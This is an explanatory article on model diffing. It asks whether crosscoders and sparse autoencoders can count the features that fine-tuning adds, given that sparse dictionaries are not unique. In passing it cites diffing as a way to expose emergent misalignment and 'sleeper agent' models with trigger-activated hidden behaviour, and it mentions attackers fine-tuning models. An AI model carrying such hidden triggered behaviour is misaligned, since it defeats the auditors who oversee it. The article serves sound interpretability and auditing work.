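# What counts as a new feature after fine-tuning when sparse dictionaries are not unique

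## What is counted when researchers look for features that fine-tuning added?

Developers usually train a large language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the same network further on a much smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples, so that it answers questions, follows instructions or refuses certain requests. The network is called the base model before fine-tuning and the fine-tuned model afterward, or the chat model if it was fine-tuned for conversation.

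Users can easily see that the base and fine-tuned models behave differently, but not what changed inside. Engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Fine-tuning might give the network new things to represent, or it might put what pretraining built to new use. Model diffing tries to find out what changed by comparing the two models' internal representations. Since 2024, one popular method has been to split the internal states of both models into small recurring components and count how many belong only to the fine-tuned model. The count is often a small fraction of the total, but interpreting that fraction requires knowing what the components are.

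### Activations, features and superposition

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, turns each token of a text into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer to predict the next token. The numbers at a given layer are the token's activations at that layer. Most of the theory treats a list of *n* numbers as a vector, an arrow in a space of *n* dimensions. The layers read from and add to one running vector per token, which researchers call the residual stream.

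A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French or the user having just asserted something false. This definition is not very precise. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, but a network may well discover something that its makers do not yet understand. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a single neuron, though they admitted that this was slightly circular.

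They were more definite about the form of a feature, which they said corresponds to a direction in activation space. Its strength on a given token is how far the activation extends along that direction. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes a case closer to fine-tuning. In several publicly released chat models, a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting it turns refusal on or off.

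If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, each layer of a network could hold only as many features as it has dimensions. A layer has a few thousand dimensions, but the concepts to be represented seem to run into the millions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in more features by letting their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as the representation of more features than there are dimensions, and traces the idea to small networks trained by Elhage and colleagues. One of these networks was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was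 absent from 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Features with overlapping directions interfere with each other. Neighbouring spokes of the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31. If two neighbouring features are both active with strength 1, a reading along the first direction gives 1.31 instead of 1, because the second feature adds 0.31. The network can still work despite such errors as long as few features are active at once. Higher-dimensional spaces can fit far more features with little overlap, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

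### Sparse autoencoders, and why a latent is not yet a feature

If superposition holds, features are hard to find because they need not line up with individual neurons. Researchers have to infer both the features' directions and how strongly each is present on each token from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. The usual tool for it in language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations as a sum of a few elements.

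Let **h** be an activation vector. The encoder of the SAE computes a list of non-negative numbers, one for each element of the dictionary:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

Here σ is a function that sets many of the numbers to zero; in the simplest version it replaces every negative number by zero and leaves the others alone. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

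$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each element *i* of the dictionary is a latent. It consists of an activation rule, which yields the value $f_i$, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, which is the vector that the latent contributes when it is active. Training adjusts all of these to minimise a loss with two main terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{h}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{h})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$$

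The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which measures the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty must include the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could reduce it by making every activation value tiny and every direction correspondingly long. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) prevents this by fixing every direction at length 1.

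The dictionaries contain many latents, but only a small share are active on any given token. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. The SAEs had between 768 and 98,304 latents. In the largest, about 44 latents were active on an average token, a figure known as the L0. None of the eight reconstructed the activations exactly.

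Leask and colleagues distinguish latents, which belong to the SAE, from features, which are properties of the input that the language model computes. Much of the literature calls both "features". The distinction matters because the SAE's loss rewards sparse and accurate reconstruction, and a latent can contribute to that without corresponding to a feature. Bricken and colleagues found thousands of latents that people could readily interpret, but remained agnostic about whether networks are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Levine raises the same worry, asking whether SAEs recover the features that a network uses or impose new coordinates on its activations. A good verbal description of a latent doesn't answer this question because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a network need not use a feature that people can describe well.

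### One dictionary for two models

A researcher could compare two models by training an SAE on each and trying to match the latents, but separate training runs introduce differences of their own. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) proposed training a single dictionary, which they called a crosscoder, on both models at once.

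The researcher runs the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned model and records, for each token, the activation vector of each at the chosen layer. The encoder reads both vectors together and computes one activation value per latent. Two decoders then use this single set of values, one to rebuild the base activation and the other to rebuild the fine-tuned activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{ft}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{ft}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}}$$

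Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation value and two decoder directions, one for each model. A crosscoder therefore treats two directions as versions of one feature if they correspond to activity on the same pieces of text, even when they point different ways. Earlier work that tracked features across the layers of one network matched them by direction instead.

The loss adds up the reconstruction errors for the two models and charges for each active latent in proportion to the sum of its two decoder lengths:

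$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert \mathbf{h}^{\text{ft}} - \hat{\mathbf{h}}^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

The search for model-specific latents depends on the sum in the last bracket. Suppose a latent has a base decoder of length 0.1 and a fine-tuned decoder of length 1.0, and its activation on some token is 3. It contributes a vector of length 0.3 to the base reconstruction and one of length 3 to the fine-tuned reconstruction, so its penalty is 3 × (0.1 + 1.0) × λ = 3.3λ. Deleting the base direction would reduce the penalty by 0.3λ. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, √(0.1² + 1.0²) ≈ 1.005, deleting the base direction would reduce it by only about 0.015λ, a twentieth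 as much.

Under the summed penalty, training drives a weak decoder direction towards zero unless it noticeably improves the reconstruction of its model's activations. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reports that the summed version yields latents that write to only one model and that the joint version does not. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the joint version strikes a better balance between accuracy and the number of active latents, and they recommended it where finding model-specific features is not the aim.

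### The relative norm difference

Once the crosscoder is trained, sorting its latents takes one line of arithmetic. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the score, which they take from Lindsey and colleagues, as follows:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(i) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert - \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\left(\lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert, \lVert \mathbf{d}_i^{\text{base}} \rVert\right)}\right)$$

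This is the relative norm difference, where "norm" means length. It ranges from 0, when only the base decoder uses the latent, to 1, when only the fine-tuned decoder does, and is 0.5 when the lengths are equal. For the latent above, the difference in lengths is 0.9 and the larger length is 1.0, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.9/1.0) = 0.95.

| Relative norm difference | Label | What it implies about the decoder lengths |
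|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | base-only | the fine-tuned decoder is at most a fifth as long as the base decoder |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | shared | the shorter decoder is at least four fifths as long as the longer |
| 0.9 to 1 | fine-tuned-only | the base decoder is at most a fifth as long as the fine-tuned decoder |

With a score of 0.95, our latent counts as fine-tuned-only, although its base decoder is not zero. Latents between the bands get no label. The cut-offs are conventions that vary between researchers. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, for example, call a latent exclusive to one model only if its relative decoder length is above 0.95 or below 0.05. The scores of shared latents can also drift from the midpoint. In the models that Minder and colleagues compared, these scores were somewhat higher because the chat model's activations were larger overall.

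The score compares only the lengths of the two decoder vectors. If the lengths are equal, the score is 0.5 whether the vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions, so researchers check the angle between them separately.

### What the first counts seemed to show

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic fine-tuned it. The latents fell into three clear groups: base-only, shared and fine-tuned-only. The base-only and fine-tuned-only groups each contained between four and five thousand latents, just under 0.5% of the dictionary.

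They read the exclusive latents as features "learned, or forgotten, during finetuning". The argument for this reading is that if the base model had represented the concept behind a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model, a base decoder direction would have helped to reconstruct the base activations, and dictionary training would have kept it. Since it was not kept, the base model presumably lacked the concept, and fine-tuning must have introduced it. Some examples fit this reading, since several base-only latents were for exchanges between a human and an assistant of a kind that Anthropic trains Claude not to have.

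However, while a latent that matters to only one model will lose its decoder direction for the other, a lost direction does not prove that the latent mattered to only one model. Minder and colleagues later showed that many latents labelled fine-tuned-only were mislabelled for this reason. Lindsey and colleagues presented their work as a preliminary note and conceded that most of the exclusive latents had no immediately clear meaning. The two groups were also nearly equal in size, which is odd on their reading because it implies that fine-tuning made the model forget roughly as many concepts as it learned.

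### Why the number matters

Model diffing is meant to save effort. Programmers review a new version of a program by reading what changed since the last one, and Lindsey and colleagues wanted safety auditors to be able to do the same with models. Fine-tuning normally takes far less computation than pretraining, so the changes should be few, and they are the ones an auditor most wants to see. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) credits such comparisons with revealing mechanisms behind emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, and behind "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour activated by a trigger.

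If fine-tuning rarely adds features, the goals it can give a model may also be limited by the concepts the model learned in pretraining. A developer or an attacker could strengthen, weaken and recombine those concepts but would seldom create a new one. An auditor with a good inventory of the base model's concepts would then know most of the concepts that make up the goals of any fine-tuned version. This would be only limited reassurance, because the same concepts can be combined into many different goals. But the inventory would be much less useful if fine-tuning routinely added concepts.

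Much earlier work suggests that fine-tuning reuses existing features. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) summarizes that work as showing that fine-tuning mainly modulates existing capabilities, but Minder and colleagues, who survey much of the same literature, say that conclusive evidence is still lacking. No theorem rules out new features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a very simple kind of network, fine-tuning can learn a feature unseen in pretraining from a limited number of examples while leaving the pretrained features intact. Whether and how often this happens in large language models is an empirical question, and counting the fine-tuned-only latents looks like a direct way to answer it.

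A feature can be new after fine-tuning in three senses. Fine-tuning may create a direction along which the base model represented nothing in particular. It may make an old direction active in new contexts, as when a direction that used to respond to written refusals begins to respond to harmful requests. Or it may give an old direction new effects, so that later layers do something different when it is active.

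Lindsey and colleagues suspected a change of use in a few thousand of their shared latents, whose two decoder directions were barely aligned or even opposed. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count a feature as new when the base model already had it. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), which describes a method for isolating the computation that fine-tuning adds, warns that the texts on which a component is active show what triggers the new computation, but not whether the base model already had the underlying representation. Minder and colleagues list a similar limitation for crosscoders, saying they cannot distinguish a latent learned in chat-tuning from an existing one whose activation pattern has shifted.

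## Why can one set of activations be split into features in several ways?

A sparse dictionary has more directions than the activation space has dimensions. As Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling*, a vector then has infinitely many exact decompositions, and a further criterion is needed to choose among them. SAEs and crosscoders use sparsity. Linear algebra therefore does not support the assumption that activations can be split in only one way, which is needed to read the number of fine-tuned-only latents as the number of features that fine-tuning added.

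A plane with three directions is enough to show how far sparsity narrows the choice. Let the directions have length 1 and point east (1, 0), north (0, 1) and north-east (1/√2, 1/√2), and let the activation be the vector (2, 1). Then for every *t* from 0 to 1,

$$(2,1) = (2-t)\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{east}} + (1-t)\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{north}} + t\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{north-east}}$$

Most of these decompositions use all three directions, but the two extremes use only two: *t* = 0 gives 2 of east and 1 of north, while *t* = 1 gives 1 of east and √2 of north-east. If sparsity means the number of active directions, the two extremes are equally sparse. If it means the sum of the weights (the L1 norm, which the SAE's penalty measures when every direction has length 1), the version with north-east is sparser, with a sum of about 2.41 rather than 3. The "right" decomposition therefore depends on how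 one measures sparsity.

Mathematicians separate two problems. The first is whether an activation has a single sparsest code, or list of weights, when the dictionary is fixed. The second is whether the activations alone determine the dictionary. SAE training has to solve both problems at once.

### Is the code unique when the dictionary is fixed?

The standard answer uses the spark, which Donoho and Elad (2003) introduced in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. If a code uses fewer directions than half the spark, every other code for the same activation uses more.

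The proof takes a few lines. Suppose two different codes **x** and **y** rebuild the same activation from a dictionary *D*. Their difference then rebuilds the zero vector, so it must involve at least spark(*D*) directions. But it cannot involve more directions than the two codes use between them. Writing ‖·‖₀ for the number of non-zero weights,

$$\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert_0 + \lVert \mathbf{y} \rVert_0 \;\ge\; \lVert \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{y} \rVert_0 \;\ge\; \text{spark}(D)$$

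If **x** uses fewer than spark(*D*)/2 directions, **y** must use more than spark(*D*)/2. In the two-dimensional example above, the spark is 3, so the theorem covers only activations that need a single direction. The vector (2, 1) needs two directions and has two equally sparse codes.

In high dimensions, the theorem can guarantee uniqueness even when many latents are active. Randomly chosen directions in *n* dimensions have a spark of *n* + 1, the highest possible value. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, that would make every code with up to 384 active latents unique, far more than the 44 or so active in Leask and colleagues' largest dictionary. But training does not choose directions at random. If a dictionary contains latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", and the "blue square" direction is a weighted sum of the other two, the spark drops to 3 and the theorem guarantees uniqueness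 only for tokens with one active latent. Computing the spark of a large dictionary is also impractical, because it requires searching through the dictionary's subsets.

A cheaper test uses the mutual coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A code is unique if it has fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active latents. However, *m* directions in *n* dimensions cannot all stay far apart, and Bruckstein and colleagues give the limit:

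$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}$$

For 98,304 directions in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.036, so the test can guarantee a unique code only when at most 14 latents are active. The dictionary with 44 active latents would fail the test even if its directions were spread as evenly as possible. Failing does not prove that the codes are ambiguous, because coherence is only a rough proxy for the spark, but it does mean that the simple guarantee does not apply to dictionaries of this size. Barez and colleagues think that high coherence is probably unavoidable in language-model activations, since the features are correlated and the networks have complicated internal structure.

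All this assumes exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) proved that for some dictionaries, given any sparse encoder, there is another that reconstructs within the same error tolerance but activates different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same decoder directions but differ in which tokens activate each latent. This complicates model diffing, because researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the texts that activate it.

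### Do the activations determine the dictionary?

Some ambiguity doesn't affect a count of new latents. One can always list the latents in another order, or double a direction's length and halve its weights. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, therefore call a sparse coding unique if every alternative differs from it only in order and scale.

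Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, showed that uniqueness in this sense is possible. Suppose that a dictionary of *m* directions generated the data, and that each example is an exact sum of *k* of them. The theorem requires that:

- codes with *k* active directions are unique for this dictionary, as in the spark condition;
- every possible set of *k* directions occurs in at least *k* + 1 examples;
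- examples that share a set vary enough to fill the whole *k*-dimensional space of that set;
- any *k* + 1 examples that do not all share a set span *k* + 1 dimensions.

Aharon and colleagues imposed such conditions on the alternative dictionary as well. Hillar and Sommer dropped that restriction and showed that, given suitable data, any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs every example with at most *k* active directions must be the original.

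These proofs require a lot of data. With randomly drawn weights, (*k* + 1) examples for each set of *k* directions suffice. For six directions taken two at a time, that is 3 × 15 = 45 examples. Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on 512 million tokens. For SAEs of that size, the same formula gives about 10⁹⁸ examples. The formula gives a sufficient number, not a minimum, so far fewer examples may be enough. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) showed that the data need not contain every combination of directions, and that small reconstruction errors cause only small errors in the recovered dictionary. It concluded that uniqueness is typical of sparse dictionary learning when enough data is available.

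"Typical" here refers to directions and weights drawn from continuous probability distributions, which is not how a language model gets its features. Some features may occur only alongside others. Nelson and colleagues' uniqueness theorem for SAEs excludes pairs of features that always occur together. It also requires low reconstruction error, varied weights and nearly perpendicular directions among latents that are active together. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, scaled to length 1, their standard SAE had an average squared error of 0.166, so the low-error requirement holds only loosely.

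The number of features is also unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar note that without an upper limit on the dictionary's size, the problem has a trivial solution in which every activation in the dataset gets its own latent. Each reconstruction is then perfect with one latent active, but the dictionary captures nothing that the activations have in common.

Even when the data determine a single dictionary, SAE training may not find it. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from dictionaries they chose, made of random directions in 768 dimensions. About 60 directions were active at a time, well under the spark theorem's limit. When the true dictionary had 3,072 directions, a common type of SAE recovered it almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.98 between learned and true directions. With 12,288 directions, the average fell to 0.18. Recovery also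 fell when some directions were much more common than others, as concepts in ordinary text are. The training method was at fault, because a method that optimises the code separately for each activation recovered nearly everything in all 16 of their settings.

Better algorithms could thus remove some of the disagreement between dictionaries, but it is less clear how much they would remove for real language models. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which artificial setting resembles real activations. Nelson and colleagues used an encoder that produced almost identical dictionaries on artificial data, but it made two runs on Pythia-160M agree slightly less than before. Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic remedy: fine-tuning the language model together with the SAE until its activations have a unique sparse code. This changes the network under study, so it is of little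 use for finding out what earlier fine-tuning did.

### Blue squares

A dictionary can also differ from the original because it scores better. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and use two of them to reconstruct a blue square. A larger SAE might learn nine latents, one for each combination, and reconstruct the blue square with only one.

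The nine-latent dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty than the six-latent one. Let "blue" and "square" be perpendicular directions of length 1, so that the activation for a blue square is their sum, a vector of length √2. The six-latent dictionary gives each of the two latents a weight of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The nine-latent dictionary has a "blue square" direction halfway between them, so it needs only a single weight of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, so the losses differ only in the sparsity term, which is about 29% lower with the composed latent. The reduction grows with the number of parts, since combining *k* perpendicular features of equal strength lowers the penalty from *k* to √*k*.

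The composed dictionary has the lower loss even when colour and shape are statistically independent and all nine combinations are equally common. The dictionary's size limits composition. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each has its own, but 100 if each combination does. A small dictionary has too few latents for the combinations, while a large one has enough and can lower its loss by representing them. Leask and colleagues found signs of such composition in the larger dictionaries that they trained on GPT-2 Small.

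They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of indivisible parts. The nine latents are complete for this example but divisible, so a researcher who knows how the example was built will prefer the six, while someone who has only the activations has less evidence for choosing between them.

The example breaks one of the conditions of the uniqueness theorems, so they do not rule out the nine latents. Every blue square gives the same vector, so blue squares span only a line, not the plane spanned by the "blue" and "square" directions. The six-latent version is not unique either, because adding any vector to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves every sum unchanged.

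Letting the strengths vary makes the split less ambiguous, because a single "blue square" latent can no longer exactly reconstruct every blue square if some are deeper blue than others. Given enough such data, Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees that six latents, with at most two active at once, must be the original six. A dictionary of seven latents must include at least four of the originals, and a dictionary of eight at least two, but with nine the theorem no longer guarantees any.

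The L1 penalty still favours composition when strengths vary. If east means "blue", north means "square" and north-east means "blue square", the vector (2, 1) from the beginning of this section represents a deep blue square. Coding it as "blue square" plus some extra "blue" gives a penalty of 2.41, compared with 3 for "blue" plus "square". If a dictionary has room for all three latents, the penalty will lead it to use the composed one.

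An invented case shows how the choice of dictionary can affect the count of new features after fine-tuning. Suppose the base model has directions for all six properties but was trained on only eight of the nine combinations, so "blue" and "square" are never active together. Fine-tuning adds blue squares, and the fine-tuned model activates both directions when given one. A researcher trains a dictionary on the activations of each model and looks for latents that only the fine-tuned model has.

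| Dictionary | Latents for the base model | Latents for the fine-tuned model | New latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| one latent per property | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| one latent per combination | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The network changed in the same way in both rows. The correct count of new features is 0 if only a new direction qualifies, and 1 if a new combination of old directions also qualifies. The dictionary size and sparsity penalty determined which definition applied, without the researcher choosing one.

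Even when fine-tuning adds a new direction, the number of new features depends on the dictionary. Suppose fine-tuning adds a fourth colour, purple, which occurs with all three shapes. The dictionary of properties grows from six latents to seven, and the dictionary of combinations grows from nine to twelve. The new colour therefore counts as one new latent in the first dictionary (14% of the fine-tuned model's latents) and three in the second (25%).

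A crosscoder avoids part of this difficulty because it runs both models on the same text. If the base model already combines "blue" and "square" by addition the first time it is given a blue square, both decoders need the composed latent, and the crosscoder will treat it as shared. If the base model represents blue squares differently, the composed latent can appear fine-tuned-only even though the base model already had both of its parts.

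### When a feature has more than one dimension

So far each feature has had one direction, but some properties seem to need several. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an openly released language model, represent concepts whose values vary continuously. The days of the week lay on a loop, and colours lay on a curved surface with hue running around it. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, the model's output also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

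Hue alone can be represented as a circle in a plane. An SAE's latent activations cannot be negative, so it might cover the plane with four latents whose directions are 90 degrees apart. It could also use the same four directions rotated by 30 degrees. If the hues are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, both versions reconstruct every hue exactly, typically use two latents per hue, and have an average L1 norm of 4/π ≈ 1.27. The loss is the same for both, so the random initialization determines which one the SAE learns.

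Adding latents allows more ways to split the activations. With eight evenly spaced directions instead of four, the average loss falls to 1.05 because each hue lies closer to some latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that, in general, the standard SAE loss favours adding directions within a feature's subspace over using only a basis, a minimal set of directions that spans the subspace. The additional latents would each respond to a narrow band of hues and would probably look interpretable, even though the network has only one circle.

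Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement tiling, and contrast it with capture, in which one small group of latents spans the whole shape and is active all over it. In a test with artificial shapes in 128 dimensions, the arrangement depended on how many latents were allowed to be active. Capture was best with about four. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated groups of latents, and with more, many redundant latents responded to each point.

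Researchers disagree about what to conclude from two different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues say that different starting points may yield different but equally valid decompositions of the same geometry. Nelson and colleagues say that if two SAEs yield different candidate mechanisms for a network, they cannot both be correct. In the compass example, each group is right about a different claim. The two sets of latents give exactly the same locations for the activations, so either can describe the plane. But at most one set can be right about the units in which the network computes, and neither is right if the network has no preferred axes in that plane.

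There is some evidence that real dictionaries differ in this way. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied latents that rarely reappear when the same SAE is retrained from another random seed. The individual directions changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned together stayed much the same. On artificial data with features confined to a few dimensions, the SAEs likewise found the right subspace but the wrong directions. Gerasimov and colleagues attribute much of the dependence on seeds to this ambiguity of basis.

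For a researcher comparing two models, the danger is a false report of novelty. Take a feature that fills four dimensions and that fine-tuning leaves entirely alone. One dictionary may describe it by four perpendicular directions, and the other by the four directions

$$\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

in the coordinates of the first. These too are perpendicular and of length 1, and they span the same four dimensions, but none of them has a cosine above 0.5 with any direction in the first dictionary. Leask and colleagues required a cosine of 0.7 before they treated two GPT-2 latents as a match. By that rule all four latents would look new, while a comparison of the two subspaces would find no difference at all.

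## How many features look new when the network has not changed?

Researchers can measure how often an unchanged network yields latents that look new by training two dictionaries on the same activations and varying only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. Because the network is the same, any latent in one dictionary without a match in the other is a false sign of novelty. The share of such latents is the no-change baseline. Researchers need this baseline to interpret the number of unmatched latents between a base model's dictionary and a fine-tuned model's.

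### Two dictionaries of one network

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Because latents have no natural order, they paired them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder vectors, which help determine when each latent is active. They counted a latent as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

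By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents, so the no-change baseline is 58%. On Llama 3 8B, a much larger network, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30%, which gives a baseline of 70%.

Even across nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent independently had a 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would have matched none of the eight. Some latents evidently recur across runs, while others appear in only one.

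Gerasimov and colleagues measured this for individual latents by training 96 SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, again varying only the seed. Each was a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents, which keeps the *k* largest latent activations on each token (here 64) and sets the rest to zero. For each latent of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75, so in a comparison of two such SAEs, about 25% of latents would look new even though the network had not changed.

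That is much lower than 58% or 70%, but the networks, layers and dictionary sizes differed, and Paulo and Belrose's rule also required the encoder vectors to match. Gerasimov and colleagues obtained nearly the same matches when they used one-to-one matching, so it does not explain the gap.

The baseline also varies within a single study, so a researcher cannot borrow one from another model or layer. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other runs. For dictionaries of 16,384 latents, the unstable share fell from 22% at layer 4 of GPT-2 to 3% at layer 10. In Gemma 2 2B, it was between 0.5% and 4% at the three layers they tested. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 10% to 47% when they doubled the dictionary from 32,768 to 65,536 latents.

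An SAE can also reconstruct activations well before its latents are stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and matched each to a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of their latents had a strict match in it. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Even when Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data for their GPT-2 SAEs from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%.

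All these figures depend on the threshold for a match, and 0.7 is lenient because two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by their effects in two vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li removed a latent's contribution from the activations, separately removed the contribution of its match in another SAE, and compared the changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of matched pairs passed, depending on the network, layer and dictionary size. Li's rule for predicting a pass from the directions alone required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. If language models behave similarly, many latents that count as matched at 0.7 have different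 effects on the output.

### Separate dictionaries and joint training

Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its fine-tuned version, each with 16,384 latents. If the no-change baseline is 25%, about 4,100 latents in the second SAE will lack a match even if fine-tuning did nothing. Now suppose fine-tuning added features that account for 82 latents, or 0.5% of the second dictionary, roughly the share that Lindsey and colleagues found with their crosscoder. If all 82 go unmatched, along with a quarter of the rest, the total is about 4,160, which is about 60 above the baseline. Only 2% of the unmatched latents are new. The researcher could detect the excess only if the baseline varied by less than about 60 latents between pairs of seeds, and would still not know which latents were new.

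A crosscoder avoids this because it learns one dictionary for both models. No features have to be matched between dictionaries, so a difference between two random starts cannot be mistaken for a difference between the models.

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) report the closest result to a no-change baseline for joint training. Their crosscoder reserves most of its latents for differences between the models and has an extra loss term for reconstructing those differences. To test whether this design would find differences where none existed, they trained it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent, they divided the length of its decoder direction for one model by the sum of the lengths for both. Among the latents reserved for differences, this ratio ranged from 0.492 to 0.506. That is roughly 0.48 to 0.52 on the relative norm difference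 scale, far below the 0.9 threshold for classifying a latent as fine-tuned-only.

This is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass. Identical models produce identical activations on every token, so whatever the latent activations are, the same decoder directions are best for both copies. The test therefore could not have revealed the kind of mislabelling that Minder and colleagues found in a crosscoder trained on two different models.

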